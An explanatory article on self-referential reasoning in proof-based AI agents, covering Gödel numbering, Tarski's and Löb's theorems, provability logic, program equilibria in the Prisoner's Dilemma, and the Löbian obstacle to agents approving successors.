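# Self-referential reasoning and cooperation among AI agents: formal obstacles and results

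## What does it mean for a formal agent to reason about itself and others like it?

Self-referential reasoning is an artificial agent's reasoning about its own proofs and source code, or about other agents that reason as it does. Its study draws on mathematical logic, game theory and AI safety research. Twentieth-century logicians found limits on what a system of axioms and rules can prove about its own proofs, and since about 2012 a small group of researchers has studied what those limits mean for a machine that decides by reasoning. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is central to much of the subject. It implies that such a machine cannot prove that all its own proofs are reliable, but it also lets certain programs cooperate in a game where textbook theory predicts that both defect.

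Standard models of rational choice leave out how an agent reasons about itself and others like it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an informal survey of the difficulties, contrasts a person playing a video game with an agent that is part of the world it acts on. The player is outside the game, acts on it only through the controller, and never has to think about himself. An embedded agent is smaller than its world, is made of the same kinds of parts, can alter those parts, and may meet copies of itself. Its own choice is also part of the world it is trying to reason about.

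### The proof-based agent

Much of the early work concerns an idealised agent that acts only on proof. It is a program with a goal, a description of its surroundings and a fixed formal theory, meaning a set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a machine can check. The program searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if this program takes action a, the goal is met", and takes action a if it finds one. Otherwise, it falls back on a default, such as doing nothing. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe the older literature as a study of logical agents that must prove that their actions meet a criterion.

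The proof search can be very crude. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) write one in a few lines of Python. The program goes through all strings of characters in alphabetical order, up to some maximum length, and runs a proof checker on each until one passes. If the maximum is too small, the search can miss even simple facts. For example, there is no proof of ten characters or fewer that a one-line program always returns "defect". A billion characters, which they estimate at about 200,000 pages, would be ample.

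*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the 2013 announcement of a paper on work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, argues for studying this design even though nobody proposes to build an AI this way. It argues that an AI that rewrites itself many times should not run an independent risk of catastrophe at each rewrite, and that a proof from true axioms adds no such risk, whereas a statistical test does. It also draws an analogy to chess. Someone who could not say how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power would be confused about the game itself and would have no hope of building a practical chess program. The announcement concedes that the analogy may fail. One commenter thought it probably did, because proof-based agents are one model of AI among a vast number, and work on any single model has little chance of being relevant. The reply was that a definite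 formalism, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it cannot do.

### Arithmetic as a language for programs and proofs

These agents usually search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* presents PA as a handful of axioms for zero, addition, multiplication, and the operation ′ that takes each number to the next, plus the scheme of induction: if a formula φ holds of 0, and holds of x′ whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. The scheme yields one axiom for each formula, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can determine whether any given sentence is one of them. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones, so checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is not.

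A theory is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Consistency is a minimal requirement, because in ordinary logic an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so an agent that acts on its proofs could justify any action. A theory is sound if it proves only true sentences. Every sound theory is consistent, but some consistent theories are not sound. For example, the theory whose only axiom is 0 = 0′ is consistent, because a world with a single object satisfies it, but the axiom is false of the natural numbers. An agent that used this theory could make serious mistakes without ever contradicting itself.

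PA's variables stand only for numbers, so it can express claims about programs or proofs only by encoding them as numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to do this by giving every expression a number. In the version described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel Numbering*, each symbol first gets its own number, such as 1 for 0, 2 for ′ and 5 for =. A string of symbols then becomes a product of powers of successive primes, with the symbol numbers as exponents. The formula 0 = 0 has symbol numbers 1, 5 and 1, so its Gödel number is 2¹ × 3⁵ × 5¹ = 2430. Decoding is just as mechanical, because a number factors into primes in only one way. For example, 18 is 2¹ × 3², which decodes to 0′, PA's name for the number one. A whole proof is a sequence of formulas, and it gets a single number in much the same way.

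Under such a coding, operations on sentences become operations on numbers. Writing ¬ in front of 0 = 0 gives the exponents 9, 1, 5 and 1 and the number 2⁹ × 3¹ × 5⁵ × 7¹ = 33,600,000, so negation is an arithmetical function that takes 2430 to 33,600,000. Rules of inference become relations between numbers. The construction ends with a formula, usually written Prf(x, y), which is true exactly when x is the Gödel number of a proof of the formula with Gödel number y. For any two particular numbers, PA proves either that the relation holds or that it does not.

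PA can represent programs in a similar way. Critch (2016) explains in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that for every computable function, an arithmetical formula relates each input to its output, and PA proves the correct output for each particular input. This holds for any programming language. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) define the agents themselves as formulas of PA with one free variable. When agent X plays agent Y, the variable in X is replaced with the Gödel number of Y, which serves as Y's source code. X cooperates with Y if the resulting sentence is true and defects if it is false.

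### Provable, and provably provable

PA can now express claims about its own proofs, so we need two notations. "PA ⊢ φ" is our statement, made from outside the theory, that PA has a proof of φ. "□φ" is a sentence of PA itself, meaning that there is a number x such that Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝), where ⌜φ⌝ is the Gödel number of φ. □φ can therefore occur as a line in a PA proof (Levine 2026, *Math for AI Safety*). For agents with limited time, there is also □ₖφ, which means that φ has a proof of at most k characters. Critch counts characters rather than lines because a three-line proof is useless if its first line is too long for any computer to store.

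Whenever PA ⊢ φ, also PA ⊢ □φ, because a proof of φ has a Gödel number and PA can verify that this number encodes a proof of φ. Other inferences between the two notations can fail, as an example from Barasz and colleagues shows. Let DefectBot be the program that defects against every opponent, and let φ be the false sentence "DefectBot cooperates with X", for some opponent X. PA easily proves ¬φ, so if PA is consistent, as mathematicians generally assume, it has no proof of φ. But PA cannot prove ¬□φ, the statement that no such proof exists, because that would amount to proving its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

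PA does not prove ¬□φ. The argument relied on the consistency of PA, because an inconsistent theory would prove everything, including φ, and by another of Gödel's theorems PA cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom gives the theory known as PA+1, and PA+1 ⊢ ¬□φ, where □ still refers to proofs in PA. A proof-based agent that required a PA proof of ¬□φ before acting would therefore search forever, even though its designer could see that ¬□φ is true. The same agent using PA+1 would find a proof quickly.

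### Sentences and programs that refer to themselves

The proof-based agent looks for proofs about "this program", so its code needs some way of referring to itself. Writing a formula's Gödel number into the formula will not do, since in the usual codings the insertion produces a new formula with a different number. The diagonal lemma gets round the difficulty. For every formula A(x) with one free variable there is a sentence D such that

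PA ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝).

The proof in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* uses an operation that takes the formula with Gödel number n and replaces its variable with the numeral for n. The operation is mechanical, so PA has a formula for it. Let B(x) be the formula which expresses that applying this operation to formula number x yields a sentence whose Gödel number has the property A. Let k be the Gödel number of B, and let D be the result of replacing the variable in B with the numeral for k. Then D expresses that applying the operation to formula number k yields a sentence whose Gödel number has the property A. Formula number k is B, and applying the operation to B yields D. So D is true exactly when the Gödel number of D has the property A, and PA proves this equivalence.

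Self-reference of this kind is harmless in itself. If A(x) is "x is even", the lemma supplies a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own Gödel number is even. In the coding described above, every expression has an even Gödel number, so the sentence is true and PA proves it. Difficulties arise for particular choices of A, especially those that involve truth or provability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns against the common claim that such a sentence "says of itself" that it has a property. The lemma guarantees only that the two sides of the equivalence have the same truth value, not the same meaning.

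The corresponding tool for programs is Kleene's recursion theorem, which shows that a program can obtain its own source code and compute with it. Programmers call this technique quining. *Embedded Agency* gives an example that uses it to write an agent and a simulated universe whose code refers to each other. The agent can then look for proofs about what the universe returns if the agent takes a given action.

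### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

Discussions of how such agents treat one another usually start with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose once whether to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. With the following payoffs (Row's first, Column's second), each does well if both cooperate, but each has a reason to defect.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
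|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. In either case, defecting raises Row's payoff by one and lowers Column's by three. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so defection dominates cooperation for both players, and they get 0 each when they could have had 2. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Authors vary the numbers (Critch uses 1 for mutual defection and 0 for the lone cooperator), but the argument depends only on their order.

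Barasz and colleagues trace one attempt to escape this conclusion to Anatol Rapoport, who argued in the 1960s that two fully rational players in the same position will reason alike and so choose alike. Each then gets 2 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect, so both should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter called this superrationality. It remains controversial among decision theorists, since a player's belief that the other is similar does not obviously give him a reason to forgo the extra unit.

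A program game replaces the assumption that the players are similar with source code they can inspect. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's source code and then picks an action. Critch and colleagues describe this as a higher-level game between the designers, whose moves are programs. The dominance argument assumed that the other side's choice stays fixed whatever one does. That assumption no longer holds between designers, because changing one program can change what the other does after reading it. A program equilibrium, a notion Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

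The simplest cooperative example is CliqueBot, which uses quining to compare its opponent's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and otherwise defects. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who switches to any other program meets defection and gets at most 0, so the pair is an equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Two DefectBots also form a program equilibrium, at 0 each, so exchanging code makes cooperation possible in equilibrium but doesn't rule out mutual defection. CliqueBot's cooperation is also brittle because, as Critch observes of the same program under another name, an irrelevant comment in one copy's code is enough to make two otherwise identical copies defect. A more robust program would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written.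 FairBot applies this idea by cooperating if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it.

### Truth, successors and peers

A proof-based agent that reasons about itself faces three tasks. One is to define truth within its theory. An agent that relies on its theory has reason to want a general statement, inside the theory, that everything the theory proves is true. To make that statement, it needs a formula that picks out the true sentences, as □ picks out the provable ones.

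Trusting a successor is a more practical matter. An agent may build a more capable agent to carry on its goals, or turn itself into one, and it cannot work out in advance every action the successor will take. But it can know that the successor will act only on proofs. To approve the design, the agent must infer "this action is safe" from "the successor has a proof that this action is safe", which is a step from □φ to φ.

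An agent that predicts a peer must also reason about itself if the peer is predicting it in turn. If two programs each try to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes, because each simulation contains another. A program can instead try to prove facts about the other without running it, but those proofs are then about a program that is itself searching for proofs about the first.

A series of workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, addressed all of these tasks. According to a notice by MIRI (2013), Yudkowsky, Herreshoff, Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász met there from 11 to 18 November 2012. They were looking for a way past the difficulty about successors, and they found a way to define truth in a logic that assigns probabilities to sentences. MIRI suggested in the notice that a similar approach, which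 nobody had yet tried, might work around Löb's theorem.

A three-week workshop with eight further participants followed in April 2013. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists an outcome for each task: an improvement to the November result on truth, work on program games that became the paper by Barasz and colleagues, and a refinement of an approach to self-modifying systems by Benja Fallenstein, a logician then at the University of Vienna.

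## Why can no such agent define truth or vouch for all its own proofs?

To state inside PA that everything PA proves is true, an agent needs a formula True(x) that holds of the Gödel numbers of true sentences and of no others. No such formula exists. Logicians usually credit this theorem to Alfred Tarski, but Gödel found a version of it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that in 1930 he was trying to use arithmetic to prove that a stronger theory was consistent. The attempt required a definition of truth, which led him to the liar paradox.

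### Tarski's theorem

A liar sentence is one like "this sentence is not true". Assuming that it is true leads to the conclusion that it isn't, and assuming the opposite leads to the conclusion that it is true after all. The self-reference can be indirect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) gives an example in which Max claims that what Agnes says is true, and Agnes claims that what Max says is not true. English remains usable despite such sentences, but a formal theory that reached the same contradiction would be useless.

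Tarski required a definition of truth to yield the equivalence True(⌜A⌝) ↔ A for every sentence A. For example, True should hold of the Gödel number of 0 = 0 exactly when 0 = 0. Suppose that PA proves all these equivalences for some formula True(x). Applying the diagonal lemma to ¬True(x) gives a sentence L such that

PA ⊢ L ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝).

Tarski's requirement for L is PA ⊢ True(⌜L⌝) ↔ L. PA therefore proves True(⌜L⌝) ↔ ¬True(⌜L⌝), which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, no formula can meet Tarski's requirement for every sentence. A similar argument shows that no formula of arithmetic correctly picks out the true sentences, even if PA doesn't have to prove that it does. Stronger axioms in the same language therefore would not help.

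Provability, by contrast, is definable, because □ is a formula of arithmetic. So truth and provability differ, and if PA is sound, some true sentences have no proof in PA. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem gives an explicit example. Applying the diagonal lemma to "x is not provable" yields a sentence G such that PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. If PA proved G, it would also prove □G, since it can verify any actual proof, and it would then prove ¬G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, which means G is true.

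### A hierarchy of languages

Tarski responded by defining truth for each language in a richer one. The language of arithmetic has no truth predicate, and a second language adds one that applies only to sentences of arithmetic. A third language adds a truth predicate for the second, and so on without end. Each predicate satisfies Tarski's requirement for the languages below it, and liar sentences cannot be formed because the grammar does not let a truth predicate apply to sentences of its own language.

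Part of this hierarchy already exists within arithmetic. Logicians sort formulas into classes Πₙ according to how often "for all" and "there is" alternate at the start, beginning with "for all". Arithmetic can define truth for each class Πₙ separately, but not for all formulas at once (Pudlák 2020, *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*). An agent whose beliefs all belonged to one class could therefore define truth for them, but its claims that some of those beliefs are untrue would generally fall outside the class, so the definition would not cover them.

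An agent that must speak about all its own beliefs has the same difficulty at every level. The belief "Everything I believe is true" must sit one level above the beliefs it covers, so it never covers itself. The logician Saul Kripke raised a related objection about pairs of speakers. If Alice and Bob each claim that everything the other says is true, each claim must sit at a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Agents that reason about one another would make such claims routinely.

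Some philosophers still defend the hierarchy. Glanzberg (2018) argues in *Complexity and Hierarchy in Truth Predicates* that hierarchies are better motivated and more workable than their poor reputation suggests. Tyler Burge proposed in 1979 that context sets the level of each use of "true", which gives Alice and Bob some room to interpret each other coherently. But defenders must still forbid the predicate "true at some level", because it would bring back the liar paradox. An agent that adopted Burge's proposal could make a series of partial claims about its beliefs, but no single statement about all of them.

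In *Outline of a theory of truth* (1975), Kripke proposed an alternative truth predicate that applies to its own language but leaves some sentences without a truth value. The construction first gives sentences that do not mention truth their ordinary values. It then gives True(⌜A⌝) the value of A wherever A has one, and repeats this step until nothing changes. In the result, A and True(⌜A⌝) either have the same value or both lack one, and the liar sentence has none.

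This construction weakens the logic. "A or not A" is no longer true for every A, and neither is the conditional True(⌜A⌝) → A. Nobody can truthfully state in this language that the liar sentence is not true, even though the construction never makes it true. Counting every sentence without a value as untrue restores classical logic. The liar sentence L then holds, but the truth predicate doesn't apply to it, so an agent using this version would have to assert L and deny that L is true. Participants in MIRI's November 2012 workshop tried replacing the truth predicate with a predicate for a sentence's probability.

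### Trust without a truth predicate

An agent can also try to trust its proofs one sentence at a time. For each sentence φ, it could adopt the statement

□φ → φ,

meaning that if φ is provable, then φ. This is the reflection principle. It is a scheme with a separate instance for each φ, so it needs no truth predicate. Pudlák calls this version local and contrasts it with uniform reflection, a single sentence that covers a whole class such as Πₙ and requires a definition of truth for that class. The local version would be enough for an agent that has to trust a successor's proofs.

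Whether PA can prove these instances depends on what it can prove about □. Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, gave three conditions that simplify an earlier set by David Hilbert and Paul Bernays. (Some authors swap the labels D2 and D3.)

| | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ | If PA proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. |
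| D2 | PA ⊢ □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ) | PA proves that if an implication and its premise are provable, so is its conclusion. |
| D3 | PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ | PA proves that if a sentence is provable, then it is provable that it is provable. |

D1 holds because PA can check any particular proof. D2 holds because joining proofs of φ → χ and φ and adding one line gives a proof of χ, and PA can carry out this argument. D3 amounts to carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA. None of the conditions allows a general step from φ to □φ, because D1 requires a proof of φ, and some true sentences, such as G, have no proof in PA.

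### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. The proof uses the diagonal lemma to get a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". PA proves each line of the following argument.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | D1, from the left-to-right half of line 1 |
| 3 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | D2, from line 2 |
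| 4 | □(□ψ → φ) → (□□ψ → □φ) | D2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | Logic, from lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | Logic, from lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | The theorem's hypothesis |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | Logic, from lines 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | Logic, from line 9 and the right-to-left half of line 1 |
| 11 | □ψ | D1, from line 10 |
| 12 | φ | Logic, from lines 9 and 11 |

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, which concerns sentences such as "if this sentence is true, then 1 = 0". Suppose the sentence is true. Then the conditional it states holds, so 1 = 0. We have shown that if the sentence is true, then 1 = 0. That is what the sentence states, so it is true, and therefore 1 = 0. The same reasoning would prove any statement, which is another way to see that arithmetic cannot define truth.

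ψ is the corresponding sentence with "provable" in place of "true". It does no damage by itself, because PA cannot in general pass from □φ to φ. Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ whatever, and they lead only to the conclusion that if ψ is provable, so is φ. The hypothesis on line 8 supplies the missing step. The proof relies on unlimited proof length, which Critch's bounded version of the theorem does not, and on a self-referential sentence, which a later relative called Payor's lemma avoids.

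### The consistency of PA

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem in which φ is a contradiction. Let ⊥ stand for a sentence that PA refutes, such as 0 = 0′. Then □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proves this statement, it proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency. The DefectBot example relied on this result.

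Löb's theorem also follows quickly from Gödel's, which came a quarter of a century earlier. Suppose that PA does not prove φ. Then PA with the extra axiom ¬φ is consistent, so by Gödel's theorem it does not prove its own consistency. This extended theory is consistent exactly when PA has no proof of φ, so it does not prove ¬□φ. PA therefore does not prove ¬φ → ¬□φ, which is the contrapositive of □φ → φ.

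Gödel's theorem limits only what a theory can prove about itself, so it does not make PA's consistency doubtful. Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent in 1936, using a form of induction that runs along an ordering longer than the natural numbers. PA cannot prove that this form of induction is valid.

In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser introduced a definition of provability under which PA proves that ⊥ is not provable. A sentence is provable in Rosser's sense if it has a proof and its negation has no proof with a smaller Gödel number. Suppose PA is consistent. Then exactly the same sentences are provable in Rosser's sense as in the ordinary one. But by Löb's theorem, PA cannot prove that ⊥ is unprovable under any definition that satisfies D1, D2 and D3. Rosser's definition satisfies D1, so it must violate D2 or D3. It therefore gives an agent little reassurance, because an agent that used it could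 no longer both combine proofs in its reasoning about provability and infer that provable sentences are provably provable.

### What an agent can prove about its own proofs

The converse of Löb's theorem is easy to prove. If PA proves φ, it also proves □φ → φ, because an implication with a provable conclusion is provable. PA therefore proves instances of the reflection principle for exactly the sentences it already proves. An agent learns nothing new from these instances, since whenever it can prove that a proof of φ would be reliable, it can also prove φ.

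Löb's theorem can keep an agent from showing that its own proofs are reliable, even when the sentence in question is true. Suppose an agent that reasons in PA is deciding whether to start a program that takes a whole number, computes its Goodstein sequence and stops when the sequence reaches 0. The agent's goal requires the program to stop for every starting number. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that it does, but Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed in 1982 that PA cannot prove this. Let φ be the sentence "the program always stops". Since φ is true, so is □φ → φ. But PA does not prove φ, so by Löb's theorem it does not prove □φ → φ either, and the agent cannot establish that a PA proof of φ would be reliable.

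### Ever stronger theories

A stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is reliable. One way to get a theory that proves reflection for PA is to add every instance of □φ → φ to PA as an axiom, where □ refers to proofs in PA. But the new theory also contains PA, so Löb's theorem applies to it and it cannot prove reflection for its own proofs. Adding reflection for the new theory produces a third theory with the same limitation, and so on indefinitely. The theory that combines the whole series is also limited in this way, because a machine can still recognise its axioms. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) states the general result that no consistent extension of PA with mechanically recognisable axioms proves its own consistency. Reflection would imply consistency, so no such theory can prove reflection for itself either.

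Consistency is a weaker assurance than reflection. PA+1, which adds to PA only the axiom that PA is consistent, does not prove every instance of reflection for PA. One instance it cannot prove, if it is consistent, is □□⊥ → □⊥, where □⊥ is the statement that PA is inconsistent. If PA+1 proved this instance, it could combine it with its axiom ¬□⊥ to prove ¬□□⊥, the statement that PA does not prove its own inconsistency. That statement is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove if it is consistent.

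A consistent but unsound theory can be wrong about what programs do. By Gödel's theorem, if PA is consistent, then so is PA with the false axiom □⊥. This theory falsely proves that a program searching PA's proofs for a contradiction will eventually find one.

John Lucas and later Roger Penrose argued from Gödel's theorem that the human mind escapes a limit that binds machines, and the fact that people readily accept PA's soundness may suggest the same. Cheng reports that most philosophers and logicians are not fully convinced by their arguments, though they disagree about what is wrong with them. One difficulty is that Gödel's method gives a true unprovable sentence only for a consistent theory, and no mechanical procedure can tell in every case whether a theory is consistent. Someone who accepts G because PA is consistent relies on an assumption that PA lacks, and a machine using PA+1 could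 make the same inference.

### Self-fulfilling sentences

Löb was answering a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel's G is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked whether a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, so that PA ⊢ H ↔ □H, is provable. The equivalence alone allows H to be either true and provable or false and unprovable. But its right-to-left half is □H → H, so by Löb's theorem PA proves H, and H is true if PA is sound. Löb credited the general theorem to the anonymous referee of his paper, who turned out to be Henkin.

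The answer depends on which formula is used to express "provable". Georg Kreisel showed in 1953 that different formulas lead to opposite answers, and Löb's argument covers only those that satisfy the three conditions. Volker Halbach and Albert Visser trace the exchange in *The Henkin sentence* (2014) and argue that the question is still philosophically interesting.

Programs can have the same property. One example is a program that searches through all PA proofs and prints "yes" if it finds a proof that it prints "yes". Let φ be the sentence "this program prints 'yes'". PA can verify from the program's code that if such a proof exists, the search will reach it and the program will print "yes". So PA ⊢ □φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem PA ⊢ φ. The program therefore finds a proof and prints "yes". The argument works whether or not the outcome is desirable. A program that deletes its own files if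 it finds a proof that it will do so will also delete them.

In the Goodstein example, the agent wanted assurance that PA's proofs are reliable about something those proofs cannot affect. Here, the program's code ensures that a proof of φ makes φ true, so PA can prove □φ → φ without assuming that its proofs are reliable in general.

### The logic of provability

Many arguments about □ use only D1, D2, D3 and Löb's theorem, and never mention numbers. Logicians collect this reasoning in a modal logic called GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas contain variables p, q and so on, the symbol ⊥, the usual logical connectives and □. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* presents it, GL has all the tautologies of propositional logic and two further axiom schemes:

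□(A → B) → (□A → □B)

□(□A → A) → □A

GL's rules allow one to infer B from A and A → B, and to infer □A once one has proved A. Its second axiom scheme is a version of Löb's theorem that PA can prove about itself. The scheme first appeared in print in a 1963 paper by Timothy Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not discuss arithmetic. D3 does not need to be an axiom, because GL proves □A → □□A from the others.

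Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures exactly the general laws of provability in PA. GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves every sentence you get by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic and reading □ as "provable in PA". For example, □p is not a law, because it holds when p is 0 = 0 but fails for some other sentences.

A machine can decide whether any formula is a theorem of GL, which is impossible for PA. The method uses finite trees in which each node assigns truth values to the variables, and □A is true at a node if A is true at every node above it. GL proves exactly the formulas that are true at every node of every such tree. The reflection principle fails this test. At a node with nothing above it, □⊥ is true because there is no higher node where ⊥ could be false, but ⊥ is false at the node itself, so □⊥ → ⊥ is false there. Deciding whether a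 formula is a theorem of GL is PSPACE-complete, so the memory required grows polynomially with the formula's length, although the running time may grow much faster.

GL also has a fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. Let A(p) be a formula in which p occurs only inside the scope of □. Then there is a formula B that does not contain p, such that

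GL ⊢ B ↔ A(B).

Any two such formulas are provably equivalent, and an algorithm can compute one from A(p). A sentence that refers to its own provability is therefore equivalent to one that does not. The restriction on p is needed because p ↔ ¬p, a simple version of the liar, has no solution.

Gödel's sentence G corresponds to A(p) = ¬□p, whose fixed point is ¬□⊥. This holds if GL ⊢ ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, or equivalently GL ⊢ □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left-to-right direction holds because ⊥ implies everything, so a proof of ⊥ yields a proof of ¬□⊥. The right-to-left direction is □(□⊥ → ⊥) → □⊥, since ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥ → ⊥, and this is an instance of the Löb axiom. G is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA.

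Similar calculations show that Henkin's H is equivalent to a tautology and that the ψ in the proof of Löb's theorem is equivalent to □φ → φ. When two programs base their choices on what PA proves about each other, a pair of equations of the same kind describes those choices. If the equations can be written in GL, a calculation in GL determines what both programs do without a search through PA's proofs.

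## Why does an agent that acts only on proof refuse to build a successor like itself?

An agent that acts only on proofs in a theory T cannot use T to show, in general, that another agent acting on proofs in T will act well. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff described this difficulty in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. The agent searches for a proof that building such a successor is acceptable, fails to find one, and falls back on its default of not building it, even though it has no evidence against the successor.

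### Approving an agent without predicting it

If a successor is more capable than its parent, the parent can't work out all its actions in advance without doing all of the successor's thinking itself, which defeats the purpose of building it. In *Vingean Reflection* (2015), Fallenstein and Soares ask how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The name refers to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer who wrote about how hard it is to predict minds greater than one's own.

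People already approve machines without knowing exactly what they will do. The article *Vingean reflection* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers chose to run it without knowing which moves it would make or how Kasparov would reply. If they could have predicted every move, they could have beaten Kasparov without the machine. But they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they could conclude that it would choose moves that tended towards winning.

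For proof-based agents, this means that the parent's argument may mention the successor's actions only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every action". For example, the parent may read the successor's code and show that, for every action, the successor takes it only after finding a certain kind of proof. It may not simulate the successor to find out which action comes next.

### What it means for a design to tile

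Suppose an agent has a description of its surroundings that gives an outcome for every available action, whether or not the agent takes it. Let Good(b) be the sentence "action b leads to the goal". For a proof-based agent with theory T, the rule is then

take action b only if T ⊢ Good(b).

A warehouse robot's goal might be to keep any shelf from collapsing. It moves a crate only if T proves that the shelves will stay up. Otherwise it stands still, which we assume is harmless.

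Building a successor S is also an action, so the parent approves it if T ⊢ Good(build S). Suppose S has the same goal and follows the same rule, but uses a theory T′ that may differ from T. If S can affect the shelves only through its own actions, T need only prove that, for every action a, if S takes a, then Good(a).

A design tiles if an agent with that design can approve a successor with the same design and goal, which can approve a successor of its own, and so on without end. The generations repeat like tiles in a pattern, hence the name. In the abstract of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the successor need only be highly similar to the original agent, including in its goals. Tiling has little value on its own, because an agent that approved every action would also approve copies of itself. The aim is a design that tiles while still rejecting harmful actions.

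### The Löbian obstacle

The parent's natural argument for building S has four steps. Here □′φ means that T′ has a proof of φ.

| Step | What T must prove | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For every action a, if S takes a, then □′Good(a) | S's code, which the parent can read |
| 2 | For every action a, □′Good(a) → Good(a) | Reflection for T′ |
| 3 | For every action a, if S takes a, then Good(a) | Steps 1 and 2 |
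| 4 | Good(build S) | Step 3 |

(Doing nothing needs no proof from S, because we have assumed that it is harmless.)

Step 2 fails when S uses the parent's own theory, so that T′ is T. The step then requires T to prove □Good(a) → Good(a) for every action a. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove Good(a) for every action, including pushing over the shelves. So if T is sound and at least one available action is harmful, T cannot prove step 2.

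Giving the successor a stronger theory does not remove the obstacle. Suppose T′ has all the axioms of T and some more, and T can verify this. Then T proves that anything provable in T is provable in T′. If T could prove reflection for T′, it could also prove reflection for T, and Löb's theorem would apply as before.

Given a proof in T of Good(a), the parent accepts the conclusion and acts on it, but it has no way to accept all such proofs in advance. If S could face only finitely many situations and always finished its search, the parent could in principle run S's code on each of them. Whenever S found a proof, the parent would have the same proof and would not need reflection. The obstacle therefore arises because the parent must approve S from its design, without first repeating all of S's reasoning.

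### Why an exact copy fails too

On a milder reading of the problem, based on Gödel's first theorem, some safe changes to an agent's code presumably have no safety proof, so a cautious agent will miss a few improvements. Schmidhuber (2005) takes this view of a machine that rewrites its own code. He argues that Gödel's limits should not worry us, because if a rewrite cannot be proved useful, humans cannot do much about it either.

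The Löbian obstacle applies even to an exact copy of the agent, which accepts the same proofs and would take the same actions in the same circumstances. It also applies when the agent leaves its own code unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, treat keeping the same code as a choice like any other, since it also determines which agent will act next. To decide today whether to leave tomorrow's decisions to itself, the warehouse robot needs the same step from □Good(a) to Good(a).

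The first agent's designers can conclude that its actions will be good because they know it acts only on proofs in T and they believe T is sound. Fallenstein and Soares want the agent to be able to justify its successor by the same argument. It cannot do so within T, because T does not prove the reflection principle it would need in place of the designers' belief.

*A simple model of the Löbstacle* describes a chain of agents that can each quit, continue or explode. Each agent considers claims about the payoffs of these options in a fixed order and acts on one that it can prove in PA. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every claim, so the agent would act on the first one it considered. An earlier agent that reasons in PA cannot rule this out. If the first claim concerns quitting for a small enough payoff, the earlier agent can accept the risk, and Löb's theorem helps it prove that continuing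 is worthwhile. If a claim about exploding comes before the correct claim about continuing, the argument fails. The earlier agent's trust is therefore not robust, because it depends on the order in which its successor considers the options.

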